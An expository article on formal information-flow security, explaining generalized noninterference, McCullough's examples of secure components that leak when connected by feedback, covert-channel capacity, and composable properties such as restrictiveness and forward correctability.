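# Why information-flow security properties can fail when secure systems are connected

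## Traces, secrets and what it means to connect two systems

An information-flow property sets a precise limit on what a person without clearance can learn about secret activity by watching the parts of a system they are allowed to see. It goes further than access control, which only determines who may read which file. A program with permission to read a secret file can still signal its contents to an outsider through its choice of harmless-looking public output, and information-flow properties are meant to prevent this. Mathematical versions date from the early 1980s, when the main concern was computers that held documents at several levels of classification. Later that decade, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy such a property yet leak secrets when connected.

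This was a problem because engineers can hardly avoid verifying large systems in parts. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, describes the usual approach as divide and conquer, in which engineers split the requirements for the whole system into tasks, assign each task to a component, and have separate teams build the components. If each component meets its own specification, the combined system should meet the overall requirements without anyone having to inspect the components again. Such inspection is often impossible anyway, because vendors are unwilling to reveal how their products work. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, had networks and off-the-shelf products in mind as well as verified components.

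A security property is composable if a connected system always has it when every component does. Composability matters all the more because, as Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) point out in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, in practice people verify only the portions of a system that bear on security. A user might then combine information from two components and learn something that neither reveals alone.

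### Events, traces and the two levels

Most of the theory uses one simple model. An event is an indivisible action, such as sending or receiving a message. A trace is one possible sequence of events, and in this model a system is the set of its possible traces. In symbols, a system is a tuple ⟨E, I, O, T⟩, where E is the set of events, I the inputs, O the outputs and T the traces. The environment controls the inputs, while the system controls the outputs and any internal events, which are neither inputs nor outputs.

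Every event is also labelled high or low. High events are secret, and low events are visible to an observer who must not learn about the high ones. Real classification schemes have more levels, but two are enough to show what can go wrong. Projecting a trace keeps some of its events and removes the rest. The projection t|L keeps only the low events of the trace t. If t = ⟨h₁, l₁, h₂, l₂⟩, where h marks high events and l marks low ones, then t|L = ⟨l₁, l₂⟩.

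The low observer sees t|L and, on the cautious assumption, knows the design of the system, that is, the whole set T. The observer can therefore list every trace that would have looked the same. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, call this list the low-level equivalent set, and it gives a concrete meaning to "learning a secret": the observer learns something about high activity when some high activity that could have happened appears nowhere on the list. (Not every gap is a leak. If a system copies all low events into a secret log, the observer can rule out many logs, but only because the observer's own actions wrote the log.)

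The standard concern in this literature is the Trojan horse, a malicious program that runs with a high user's permissions and tries to pass what it finds to an accomplice at the low level. A good definition of security must therefore account for the possibility that such a program will choose high inputs to signal to the accomplice.

Many authors add input totality, the assumption that a system can never refuse an input: if t is a trace and e is any input, then t followed by e is also a trace. A refusal would itself convey information. For example, if a shared buffer blocks when full, a low user who finds it blocked learns that somebody else has been filling it, even though they received no output saying so. With input totality, as Brackin and colleagues explain, information enters only through inputs and leaves only through outputs, which makes the theory much simpler. They add that a system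 without input totality may still be secure, but their definition does not cover it. Mantel finds the assumption too restrictive and drops it. McLean also drops it, but requires that any two systems being connected can each accept what the other sends.

### From noninterference to generalized noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the first influential definition, under which one group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's actions do not affect what the second can see. For a deterministic machine, this means that deleting all of the first group's commands from any input sequence does not change the output to any member of the second group.

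The test works because a deterministic machine gives exactly one output for each sequence of inputs. In a concurrent system, two runs with identical inputs may produce different outputs depending on which process goes first, so there is no single "output after deletion" to compare with the original. A difference between two runs might come from a secret or from the scheduler. The usual solution is to use a possibilistic property, which considers only which traces can occur and ignores how probable they are.

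Generalized noninterference, or GNI, is McCullough's possibilistic extension of noninterference. Its definition starts with a perturbation, which inserts or deletes high inputs in any possible trace. The result may not be a possible trace, since the high outputs may no longer fit the new inputs. GNI holds if changing only the high outputs, a step called the correction, can always make the sequence a possible trace again. The low events stay the same, so the low observer cannot tell the original run from the altered one.

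Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, give a compact version in symbols. Write σ|HI for the high inputs of a trace σ. A system with trace set T satisfies GNI if

∀σ₁, σ₂ ∈ T  ∃σ ∈ T :  σ|L = σ₁|L  and  σ|HI = σ₂|HI.

Any possible low view can occur together with any possible high inputs. In this version, which goes back to McLean, each trace records inputs and outputs step by step, so specifying the inputs also specifies their timing. Where traces are bare sequences of events, Zakinthinos and Lee require a matching trace for every way of interleaving high inputs with the low events.

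*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a machine that holds one secret bit h and prints one public bit, choosing freely between printing 0, printing 1 and printing h. Here h is the high input, and each trace is written as a pair with the secret first. All four pairs are possible: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The machine satisfies GNI because both secrets remain possible whichever public bit the observer sees. If the machine instead always prints h, only (0,0) and (1,1) are possible. It then fails GNI, which requires the trace (0,1), combining the secret from (0,0) with the public bit from (1,1).

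The passing machine also shows a weakness of possibilistic definitions. If it picks its three options equally often, the public bit equals the secret two times out of three, so an observer who guesses that they match will usually be right. McLean concedes that possibilistic models have limits but defends them as much simpler than probabilistic ones.

Neither machine has high outputs, so neither needs a correction. Halpern and Petride describe a system that does. It has four traces, in which the low output copies the low input and the high output is 1 exactly when the high and low inputs differ. If the high input changes from 0 to 1, the old high output is wrong. Flipping the high output as well makes the trace possible again and leaves the low events unchanged. The low user affects what the high user sees, which GNI allows because this influence reveals nothing secret to the low user.

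Definitions of GNI differ on when the correction may change high outputs. McCullough and Mantel allow this only after the point at which the input changed. In Mantel's form, if β followed by α is a trace and α contains no high inputs, then for every high input c there must be some α′, with the same low events as α and again no high inputs, such that β, c, α′ is a trace. A matching rule covers deletion of a high input. McLean drops the timing condition for simplicity, as do Zakinthinos and Lee, and both report that this changes none of their results.

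The timing condition can change whether a particular system passes, though. Suppose a machine shows the high user a random bit p and later prints a public bit, which is p if the machine has received an even number of high inputs by then and the opposite of p if it has received an odd number. Without the timing condition this machine passes, because a different p would always explain the same public bit. But a Trojan horse that has read p can control the public bit by deciding whether to send one more input. McCullough's version rejects the machine because p has already appeared by the time the extra input arrives, and the correction may not go back and alter it.

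Whether a system satisfies GNI also depends on what counts as visible to the observer. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) describes a system called Little, which prints public values and may read any number of secret inputs between two printings. If the observer sees only the sequence of printed values, Little satisfies GNI. But if every step takes a noticeable amount of time, a pause between two printings reveals a secret input, and Little fails to satisfy GNI.

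### Joining two systems

To connect two systems is to let some outputs of one serve as inputs of the other. Suppose the systems have event sets E₁ and E₂ and trace sets T₁ and T₂, and that they share only the events that pass between them. A sequence t of events from both is then a trace of the whole exactly when

t|E₁ ∈ T₁  and  t|E₂ ∈ T₂.

A sequence of events is a trace of the connected system if each component's own events, taken in order, form a trace of that component. Suppose a mail filter receives a letter (a) and passes it on (m), and an archive takes in the letter (m) and prints a receipt (b). The sequence ⟨a, m, b⟩ is a trace of the pair because ⟨a, m⟩ is possible for the filter and ⟨m, b⟩ is possible for the archive. If the archive never prints a receipt before the letter arrives, ⟨a, b, m⟩ is not a trace of the pair. Once the two are connected, m is an internal event that nobody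 outside can supply.

In a product, the two systems share no events. In a cascade, the first system feeds the second and gets nothing back. In feedback, each system feeds the other. McLean describes feedback as a front end connected to a back end. The front end takes the user's input and sends something to the back end, then takes the reply and answers the user, so it goes through two steps for each step the user takes.

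His basic cascade and feedback are more restrictive than most real connections. In the cascade, for example, all of the first system's output goes to the second, which has no other input. He loosens this by adding an identity system, which copies its input to its output and so acts as a wire to the outside world. Feedback with identity systems attached gives hook-up, or general composition, the case that matters most for networks, in which two systems can exchange messages in both directions and each can also communicate with the outside.

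### Why the existing theory of composition does not help

Computer science already had a theory of when correct parts make a correct whole, but it covers trace properties, which are a different kind of property from information-flow security. A trace property can be judged by looking at one trace at a time. Clarkson and Schneider give the example "never write to the network after reading a file." Formally, a trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when all the system's traces are in P (T ⊆ P). Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of two trace properties: a safety property, which rules out something bad, and a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually.

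In *Composing Specifications*, Lamport and Abadi (1993) developed what others call the Abadi–Lamport composition principle for properties of this kind. Each component i guarantees Mᵢ as long as its environment meets an assumption Eᵢ. Suppose that the component guarantees together imply a guarantee M for the whole system, and that each Eᵢ holds whenever the outside world meets an assumption E and every component keeps its guarantee. Then the system guarantees M under E. Lamport and Abadi acknowledge that this argument is circular, since every Mᵢ depends on Eᵢ and every Eᵢ depends on the Ms. It is not always valid, and much of their work goes into proving that it holds under fairly weak conditions.

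The two one-bit machines prove that GNI falls outside this theory. Suppose GNI were a trace property, with some set P of acceptable traces. The machine with four traces satisfies GNI, so all four would lie in P. The machine that always prints its secret has two of those traces and no others, so it would also satisfy GNI, but it doesn't. Hence no such P exists. McLean makes a similar argument, as do Zakinthinos and Lee. The second machine fails because it lacks the trace (0,1), although its trace (0,0) is acceptable by itself.

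Clarkson and Schneider called such properties hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when its whole trace set T is a member. Hyperproperties can also express requirements other than secrecy. For example, a limit on average response time over all of a system's runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

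A programmer who turns a loose design into working code normally settles choices that the design left open, which removes traces. Removing traces never breaks a trace property, but it can break GNI, as it did when the one-bit machine could no longer print anything other than the secret. Properties like GNI are also hard to check with ordinary tools. According to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), the modelling language Alloy can only test whether a property holds in each trace separately, and its notation had to be extended before it could compare traces. Lamport and Schneider work around the same limit in the logic TLA by describing several copies of a system running side by side, then showing how to build the third trace that GNI requires from any two given traces.

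Hook-up also removes traces. On its own, a component may receive any input at any moment, but once connected, it receives on the shared channels only what its partner sends. A plain trace property still holds after the connection, because each component's share of a joint trace is one of that component's own traces, all of which satisfy the property. GNI, however, requires a correcting trace when the high inputs change, and after the connection both components must allow that trace.

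## Two secure systems that leak once connected

For some pairs of secure components, no such trace exists. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) proposed a property meant to survive connection, and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) described two components that each satisfy GNI but leak when connected. The easiest example to follow is a different pair, two machines that count secret messages. It appears in the Romulus report by Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, which reuses material from *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990). They present it as a counterexample to deducibility security, which is weaker than GNI, but the machines also satisfy GNI.

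### Deducibility security

Ian Sutherland proposed deducibility security, also known as nondeducibility, in 1986. In the version that Brackin and colleagues use, a system has the property if every possible low view is consistent with every possible sequence of high inputs, so the low observer can never rule one out. The formula is the same as Halpern and Petride's compact formula for GNI, but the property is weaker when traces are bare sequences of events, because σ|HI then doesn't record where the high inputs fell among the low events. For example, a machine might accept high inputs at any time and be able to print *idle* once, but only before any high input arrives. It satisfies deducibility security because whatever the high user sent could have come after *idle*. It fails GNI because inserting a high input before *idle* makes the trace impossible, whatever changes are made to the high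 outputs.

Brackin and colleagues defend deducibility security as a test for a complete system. Suppose a low user learns a classified fact from what they see. If the system held no secrets at the start and creates none itself, the fact can only be true because some high user entered something. The low user can then rule out that the high users entered nothing. But deducibility security prevents low users from ruling that out, so a system with the property cannot have leaked the fact, whatever Trojan horses it contains.

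Like GNI, the property restricts only what an observer can deduce with certainty. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) states it as the condition that if p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0, then p(H | L) > 0, where H is a history of high inputs and L is a history of low inputs and outputs.

He objects that the condition is symmetric, since p(H | L) is positive exactly when p(L | H) is. Suppose a low user enters a number and the system shows it to a high user, who must then enter a different one. The low user can rule out one high input, but only because they chose that number themselves, and they have learned nothing secret. Deducibility security still rejects this system. Input totality avoids the problem because a system that must accept every input cannot forbid the repeated number.

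### Two machines that count

Machine A has a left channel and a right channel. It receives high messages and may send high messages on the right. At some point it sends the low message *stop*, also on the right. It then prints *odd* or *even* on the left, depending on whether the total number of high messages received or sent before *stop* was odd or even. To satisfy input totality, suppose A keeps accepting high messages after *stop* but does not count them.

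Machine B is nearly a mirror image of machine A. Its high outputs leave on the left, and it prints *odd* or *even* on the right. The important difference is that B receives *stop* as a low input on its left channel, so it does not determine when to stop.

If i is a high input and o a high output, these are four of A's traces:

- ⟨stop, even⟩
- ⟨i, stop, odd⟩
- ⟨i, o, stop, even⟩
- ⟨o, stop, odd⟩

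A low observer who sees *stop* and then *even* cannot tell whether a high input occurred, because A may have followed it with a high output. If the observer sees *odd* instead, it could come from a single input or a single output. However many messages the high user sends, A can make the total odd or even by sending one high output or none. A is therefore deducibility secure, and so is B by the same reasoning.

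GNI takes more checking, because a perturbation changes the high inputs at a particular point, and McCullough's version lets only later high outputs change in response. Inserting a high input before *stop* in ⟨stop, even⟩ gives ⟨i, stop, even⟩, which is impossible because the total is now one. Adding a high output directly after the new input gives ⟨i, o, stop, even⟩, which is possible. This correction works in any trace, because the input and output together raise the total by two.

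Deleting an input before *stop* lowers the total by one, and adding a high output in its place restores it, so ⟨i, stop, odd⟩ becomes ⟨o, stop, odd⟩. Inputs after *stop* don't count toward the total, so changing them requires no correction. Repeating these steps handles changes to several inputs. The low events and all high outputs that precede the change stay the same, so A satisfies even the strict form of GNI.

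B passes by the same steps, with one complication. When someone inserts a high input just before *stop*, the correcting output has to leave B before *stop* arrives, and B has no control over when that happens. GNI accepts the correction because ⟨i, o, stop, even⟩ is a possible trace of B, and it requires nothing more. (McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, does not let a machine depend on that gap.)

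### The connected pair

Now join A's right channel to B's left. Every high output of A becomes a high input of B, every high output of B becomes a high input of A, and A's *stop* is the *stop* that B receives. People outside can still send high messages to A on its left and to B on its right. Let x be an outside message to A, m a message from A to B, and n a message from B to A. Some traces of the pair are:

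| Trace of the connected pair | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨stop, A prints even, B prints even⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨m, stop, A prints odd, B prints odd⟩ | 1 | 1 |
| ⟨m, n, stop, A prints even, B prints even⟩ | 2 | 2 |
| ⟨x, stop, A prints odd, B prints even⟩ | 1 | 0 |
| ⟨x, m, stop, A prints even, B prints odd⟩ | 2 | 1 |

Both machines count every message that passes between them. Suppose S such messages pass before *stop*, while X outside messages reach A and Y reach B. A's total is X + S and B's is Y + S, so the totals differ by X − Y. The machines therefore print different words exactly when X + Y is odd. An observer who sees one print *odd* and the other *even* knows that at least one high message came from outside. The connected pair satisfies neither deducibility security nor GNI.

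When the machines are connected, the corrections that worked for each one alone undo each other. Take the trace ⟨x, stop, A prints odd, B prints even⟩ and delete x. A can still print *odd* if it sends a high output m. But m is also an input to B, which now has a total of one and can print *even* only if it sends a high output n. Because n is an input to A, it brings A's total to two, and A can no longer print *odd*. Any further message changes both totals together, so A still can't print *odd* while B prints *even*.

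A similar failure occurs in cryptography when someone adds the same random key to two messages. The key hides each message on its own, but an eavesdropper can cancel it by subtracting one ciphertext from the other. Here the messages between the machines act as the key. They hide the outside inputs from anyone who sees only one of the printed words, but they cancel when the observer compares the two.

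A Trojan horse that controls the outside high messages can use this to leak one bit per run without error, by sending either one message or none. Brackin and colleagues regard this as a small leak, but say it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. The example also depends on feedback, meaning that messages pass in both directions. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback is the only kind of connection that can break GNI.

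### "Nothing to cancel"

McCullough's 1988 pair of systems leaks through a message that passes between its components, C and D. McLean (1994) retells the example in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* and adds probabilities. C accepts high inputs and answers each with a high output. It may also receive the low input *cancel*, and some time later it sends a low *cancel* of its own. If C has answered all its high inputs by then, it may but need not also print *nothing to cancel*. D works the same way, except that it sends no *cancel* and checks for unanswered inputs when *cancel* arrives.

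Each component satisfies GNI. If someone inserts a high input before the check, the correction adds C's or D's answer immediately after it, so that nothing is outstanding at the check. If someone deletes an input, the correction also deletes any answer to it. A component that printed nothing in the original trace may print nothing in the new one, because printing is optional.

To connect them, McCullough sends C's high outputs and its *cancel* to D, and D's high outputs back to C. Nobody outside can send anything to D. Each answer becomes a new input to the other component, so a high message that enters the loop goes back and forth indefinitely. The total number of unanswered inputs at C and D always equals the number of high messages that have come in from outside. Because *cancel* passes from C to D as a single event, both checks happen at the same moment.

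C and D can therefore both print *nothing to cancel* only if no high message has entered. An observer who sees both print it knows that the high user sent nothing before the *cancel*. GNI fails because, if a high input is inserted before the *cancel* in that trace, no correction can make the result a possible trace.

McLean assumes that a component with nothing outstanding prints the message half the time. A Trojan horse can signal by blocking all high input or by letting some in. If it lets one message in, and the message is equally likely to be at C or at D when *cancel* comes, the component holding it stays silent and the other prints half the time. This gives McLean's figures:

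| What the low observer sees | High input blocked | High message in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prints | 25% | 50% |
| Only C prints | 25% | 25% |
| Only D prints | 25% | 25% |
| Both print | 25% | 0% |

The capacity of such a channel is the highest average number of bits per use that a sender can transmit reliably. McLean puts it at about 0.17 bits per symbol, where a symbol is one run ending in *cancel*, though the exact value is slightly lower. In half of all runs, exactly one component prints. This happens equally often whether or not the Trojan horse has sent a message, so those runs carry no information. In the other runs, neither component prints if a message is in the loop. If the Trojan horse has blocked all input, it is equally likely that both print or that neither does.

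Engineers call this a Z-channel with an error probability of one half. One of its two signals always arrives correctly, and the other has a one-in-two chance of changing into the first. *Exercise 3.11Z*, from LNTwww's online course in communications engineering, calculates the channel's capacity as log₂(5/4), or 0.322 bits. Only half the runs are usable, so the connected pair has half that capacity, about 0.161 bits per run. The Trojan horse needs a little over six runs to send each bit, and its best code blocks the high input in two runs out of five.

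McLean describes the Trojan horse as flooding the system, but his figures fit a single message in the loop. Messages never leave the loop, so in a real flood they would accumulate. If each message is equally likely to be at C or at D, then in nearly every run both components soon have a message outstanding and neither prints. The capacity then approaches 0.56 bits.

An observer who sees only C still has a channel with a capacity of about 0.05 bits, because C prints in half the runs when the Trojan horse blocks high input and in a quarter when one message is circulating. McLean points out that a single low output of the connected system is already a channel.

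### Whether the connection created the leak

C and D arguably leaked before anyone connected them. If C is slow, a Trojan horse can send it high messages so quickly that some are still outstanding when C sends its *cancel*. The chance that C prints *nothing to cancel* then falls below 50%, and a low user can detect the change over many runs. If the Trojan horse keeps C permanently busy, C alone is a Z-channel with a capacity of 0.322 bits, twice that of the connected pair with one message in the loop. GNI does not detect this leak because it ignores probabilities. On this view, feedback only makes an existing leak worse. Brackin and colleagues likewise warn that composition can turn small leaks into large ones.

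McLean raises this objection himself and grants that feedback might work this way, but he replies that feedback can also create a channel where there was none. Suppose C and D are so fast that they answer every high message before the Trojan horse can produce another. Each component, used alone, then has nothing outstanding when the check comes, so it prints half the time whatever the Trojan horse does, and its capacity is zero. Speed does not help once they are connected, because a message that leaves C goes straight to D and comes straight back. One of them always has something outstanding, so the 0.161 bits remain.

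The counting machines are another example, with a larger leak. Suppose A tosses a coin immediately before *stop* and sends one extra high message if it lands heads. A's total is then equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the high users have done, so the observer learns nothing from its printed word. B cannot do this because it gets no warning before *stop*, but it can send high messages at random intervals, so rapidly that no user can react in time to influence the parity. Each machine alone then has a capacity of zero, or as near to zero as its speed allows. When the machines are connected, each printed word is still equally likely to be odd or even, but an observer who compares the two words learns a full bit per run.

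The objection still has some force. C's capacity was zero only as long as its users were slower than C, and D is just as fast as C. One could say that C would always have leaked with a fast enough user, and that the connection supplied one. B's random messages depend on slow users in the same way. Still, someone who tested C and D separately, with the users each was built to serve, would have measured no leak, even with a test that took probabilities into account. McLean's reply matters more for anyone who has to approve components one at a time.

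Both examples also assume that messages arrive instantaneously. The definition of connection implies this because a message is a single event in both components' traces. McLean states the assumption and notes that McCullough needs it too. If a high message could be in transit between C and D when *cancel* came, neither component would have anything outstanding and both could print, so seeing both print would no longer prove that the high user had sent nothing. In the counting-machine example, if B sends a message just before *stop* reaches it, and the message arrives at A after A has stopped, B counts it and A doesn't, so the printed words can differ without any outside input.

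Much of the leak remains when circulating messages are delayed. Suppose *cancel* still arrives at once, but a circulating message spends a tenth of its time in transit. Both components then print in 2.5% of the runs with a message in the loop, compared with 25% when the Trojan horse blocks high input, so seeing both print no longer proves that the loop was empty. The connected system now satisfies GNI, because an inserted high message could always have been in transit at the crucial moment, but the Trojan horse can still send about 0.10 bits per run.

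## Restrictiveness and forward correctability

Of the two counting machines, B causes the failure. When B's total is even, it prints *even* if *stop* arrives next, but *odd* if a high input arrives first and *stop* follows immediately. A high input followed by *stop* therefore affects low output differently from *stop* alone, and GNI permits this.

Brackin and colleagues explain the fault in terms of the machine's state. The facts about a system's past that affect its future low behaviour make up its low-level state. Whether the total is odd or even is part of B's low-level state, because it determines which word B will print once *stop* arrives. It is not part of A's, because A can always send one more high message before it sends *stop*. McCullough's composable property, restrictiveness, requires that high inputs never change the low-level state.

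### The definition of restrictiveness

Write s —β→ s′ if the sequence of events β can take a machine from state s to state s′. The definition uses two equivalence relations, both written ≈. Two states are equivalent if they differ only in high information, and two sequences are equivalent if they contain the same low events in the same order. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

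1. Input totality: in every state, the machine can accept every input.
2. The input condition: if s₁ —β₁→ s₁′ for a sequence of inputs β₁, then for every state s₂ ≈ s₁ and every input sequence β₂ ≈ β₁ there is a state s₂′ ≈ s₁′ such that s₂ —β₂→ s₂′.
3. The output condition: if s₁ —γ₁→ s₁′ for a sequence of outputs γ₁, then for every state s₂ ≈ s₁ there are an output sequence γ₂ ≈ γ₁ and a state s₂′ ≈ s₁′ such that s₂ —γ₂→ s₂′.

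Since β₂ may be empty, a high input on its own must leave the machine in an equivalent state. The sequences ⟨i, stop⟩ and ⟨stop⟩ are also equivalent, so they must lead to equivalent states. The output condition is more lenient because the machine controls what it sends, so γ₂ may contain more or fewer high outputs than γ₁. The input condition allows no extra outputs, because the machine does not control when the next input comes.

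The analyst chooses which states of a machine to treat as equivalent, but no choice makes B restrictive. Before *stop*, a high input takes B from an even total to an odd one, so the input condition requires those two states to be equivalent. *Stop* then takes them to two states that must also be equivalent. But B can print only *even* from one of these and only *odd* from the other, which violates the output condition.

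A is restrictive if we treat all its states before *stop* as equivalent. If A can send *stop* when its total is even, then it can reach the same state from an odd total by sending a high message and then *stop*.

A restrictive machine also satisfies GNI, even in McCullough's strict form. Inserting a high input into a trace leaves the machine in a state equivalent to the one it was in before. It can then follow the rest of the trace step by step, receiving the same inputs and producing the same low outputs, so only later high outputs need to change. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness is the same as their noninterference.

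### The hook-up theorem

The hook-up theorem shows that connecting two restrictive machines, P and Q, produces a restrictive machine. A state of the combined machine is a pair of states (p, q), and two such states are equivalent if their P parts are equivalent and their Q parts are equivalent. Messages between P and Q are internal events of the combined machine, and the proof treats them as outputs.

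Each machine accepts its share of the inputs from outside and ends in an equivalent state, so the pair does too. The pair is therefore input total and satisfies the input condition.

The output condition takes more work, but checking a single event e is enough because longer sequences follow by repeating the argument. Suppose e takes the pair from (p₁, q₁) to (p₁′, q₁′), and let (p₂, q₂) be a starting state equivalent to (p₁, q₁). Suppose also that P produces e; the argument for Q is the same.

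- By P's output condition, some output sequence γ ≈ ⟨e⟩ takes p₂ to a state p₂′ ≈ p₁′. This sequence may contain high outputs that did not occur before.
- Some outputs in γ may go to Q, which receives them as inputs. Because γ and ⟨e⟩ have the same low events, the part of γ that reaches Q is equivalent to the part of ⟨e⟩ that reaches Q.
- By Q's input condition, Q's part of γ takes q₂ to a state q₂′ ≈ q₁′.
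- Hence γ takes the pair from (p₂, q₂) to (p₂′, q₂′), which is equivalent to (p₁′, q₁′).

The argument fails for GNI at the third step. If Q satisfied only GNI, it might have to answer P's extra high messages with corrections of its own. Those would reach P as new high inputs and might require another correction, as happened with the counting machines. A restrictive Q can absorb the messages. It may later have to send different high messages to produce the same low output, but P can absorb those in the same way.

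A small change would make B restrictive. Suppose B keeps counting after *stop* until it prints. If the total is odd at *stop*, B can still send one more high message and print *even*. When this version runs with A, the printed words can differ without any outside message, because A doesn't count the messages B sends after *stop*. The pair can also avoid a probabilistic leak if each system tosses a coin to decide whether to send a last message, A immediately before *stop* and B immediately before it prints. All four combinations of words are then equally likely, whatever the high users do.

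Making only one of the machines restrictive does not prevent the leak. A is restrictive and the original B satisfies GNI, yet the pair leaks. McLean complained in 1994 that nobody knew how restrictiveness composes with other properties. The counting machines show that it does not always compose securely with GNI when messages pass in both directions.

### Untrusted programs

Restrictiveness also fills a gap in the Bell–LaPadula model, an older set of rules for access to classified data. Under that model, an untrusted program may read only from files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. Some programs, such as file servers, cannot follow these rules because they have to read and write at every level. The model exempts them as "trusted processes" but provides no standard for judging whether they deserve that trust.

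Brackin and colleagues propose restrictiveness as that rule, and for everything else they apply the Bell–LaPadula limits to messages. An untrusted program may receive only inputs at or below its level and send only outputs at or above that level. Any program confined this way is restrictive, whatever its code does, provided it accepts every permitted input and all its internal data is treated as being at its own level.

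This is easy to check with two levels. A high program sends no low outputs, so all its states can be treated as equivalent for the low observer, and both conditions hold automatically. Because a low program receives no high inputs, its equivalent states are identical, and so are its equivalent input sequences. It therefore has the same options in both cases.

The hook-up theorem therefore implies that a system is restrictive if each component is either proved restrictive or untrusted and confined. A Trojan horse in a confined program can read high data and send any high messages, but the restrictive components do not pass its signals to the low level. Engineers need to inspect only the trusted components, as long as a reliable mechanism confines the others.

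### Forward correctability

Restrictiveness refers to a machine's internal states. In *Security and the Composition of Machines*, Johnson and Thayer (1988) introduced forward correctability, which refers only to traces. In Mantel's formulation, a system has this property if it satisfies the strict form of GNI and also meets two conditions on high inputs that come immediately before a low input. Let c be a high input, v a low input, β any sequence of events and α a sequence without high inputs:

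- If β, v, α is a trace, there must be a trace β, c, v, α′.
- If β, c, v, α is a trace, there must be a trace β, v, α′.

In both cases, α′ must have the same low events as α and no high inputs. Strict GNI already requires corrections to come after the change. Forward correctability adds that when a low input directly follows the change, it must be possible to make the correction after that input.

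A has no low inputs, so the two extra conditions never apply to it, and it is forward correctable because it satisfies strict GNI. B is not forward correctable, because inserting a high input i before *stop* in ⟨stop, even⟩ would require a trace that begins ⟨i, stop⟩ and has *even* as its only later low event. B has no such trace, since its total is already one when *stop* arrives and nothing it does later can change that total. The version of B that keeps counting after *stop* meets this requirement, because ⟨i, stop, o, even⟩ is one of its traces.

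The property also identifies D as the faulty component in McCullough's own example. D checks for unanswered messages when *cancel* arrives, so it has no time to answer a high input that came just before. C checks only when it sends its own *cancel*, so it has time to answer.

Forward correctability is composable because it stops two machines from having to correct each other before the same low event. Suppose P must send an extra high message m to Q before P's next low output v. If v also goes to Q, Q receives m immediately before a low input, and forward correctability guarantees that Q can postpone its correction until after v. If v does not go to Q, Q does not have to react before v. Q's correction may require another one from P, but each round moves past at least one low event, and a trace contains only finitely many, so the corrections eventually end.

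Johnson and Thayer's proof relies on what they called a zipping lemma. Mantel later generalized this lemma and used it to show that an even weaker property is composable. According to Zakinthinos and Lee, restrictiveness and a variant called n-forward correctability are composable because they eliminate one of the conditions that make GNI fail under feedback.

Every restrictive machine is forward correctable. A high input does not change its low-level state, so the machine can accept the next low input and then follow the old trace. But a forward correctable machine need not be restrictive. For example, a machine might print *ready* and then 0 or 1. If no high input arrives before *ready*, it chooses between 0 and 1 at the end. If one does arrive, it chooses immediately but keeps the choice hidden until it prints the digit.

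The machine is forward correctable because it can print either 0 or 1 with or without the high input. It is not restrictive, because the high input can lead to a state from which only 0 can follow or to one from which only 1 can follow. The input condition requires both states to be equivalent to the starting state, and hence to each other, but the two states do not allow the same outputs. The low observer cannot tell when the output was determined, so the machine is harmless even though it is not restrictive.

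### The cost of a composable property

Both properties also reject B when it will never run with a machine like A, because a composable property must account for every component that B could be connected to. B satisfies GNI by itself, and only feedback can break GNI, so an engineer could safely use B in any system of GNI-secure components where messages never travel in a loop.

Other composable properties reject more systems than restrictiveness does. For example, restrictiveness accepts a system that only copies low events into a secret log. Zakinthinos and Lee point out that separability rejects this system because it forbids low events from influencing high ones. McLean nevertheless prefers separability because he considers it simpler than restrictiveness and just as secure.

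Input totality excludes another large group of systems, in which programs send requests to a shared server and wait for replies. A high request can block low activity while the program waits for the reply. Engineers can avoid the wait by splitting each transaction in two, so that the program finishes after sending its request and treats the reply as a new input. Brackin and colleagues find that this makes models complicated.

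A different solution sets one group of conditions for servers and another for the clients that call them. A server and a client that meet their conditions form a restrictive system. The most demanding condition is that a server must be able to handle a high-level request without first finishing a lower-level task. A server that puts requests in a simple queue does not meet this condition.

The condition prevents a small leak. Suppose a client receives a high input that requires the server, followed by a low input that does not. If the server must produce some low outputs before it replies, the client cannot respond to the low input until those outputs have appeared, so the high input rules out one possible order of low outputs. Brackin and colleagues consider this channel small and hard to control, and they allow designers to leave the condition out of the proof and handle the leak in a separate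 covert-channel analysis. Servers that call other servers might all wait for one another, but the proof covers them if engineers can rank the servers so that each one calls only servers of lower rank.

Input totality can also be relaxed a little. In the version of restrictiveness for many security levels, a machine may refuse inputs at the lowest level, as long as equivalent states refuse the same inputs. Such a refusal depends only on information that the low observer may have anyway. Zakinthinos and Lee suggest replacing input totality in their own theory with a requirement that connected systems accept each other's messages. They say this would complicate the presentation but leave the results unchanged.

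Restrictiveness does not cover timing or probability. Brackin and colleagues say the finished system needs separate measures against timing channels. Their theory also cannot distinguish a good guess from a bad one. For example, the one-bit machine that prints 0, 1 or its secret is restrictive, even though its output can be a good clue to the secret. The hook-up theorem does not limit how much such leaks can grow when machines are connected.

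McCullough's original 1987 definition used traces, and Brackin and colleagues call proofs with it "extremely difficult" because they required complicated inductions over every way of extending a sequence. Jim Alves-Foss and Karl Levitt responded with a condition on extensions by a single event, while McCullough moved to the state-based version. Both changes made proofs easier but also made the property stronger.

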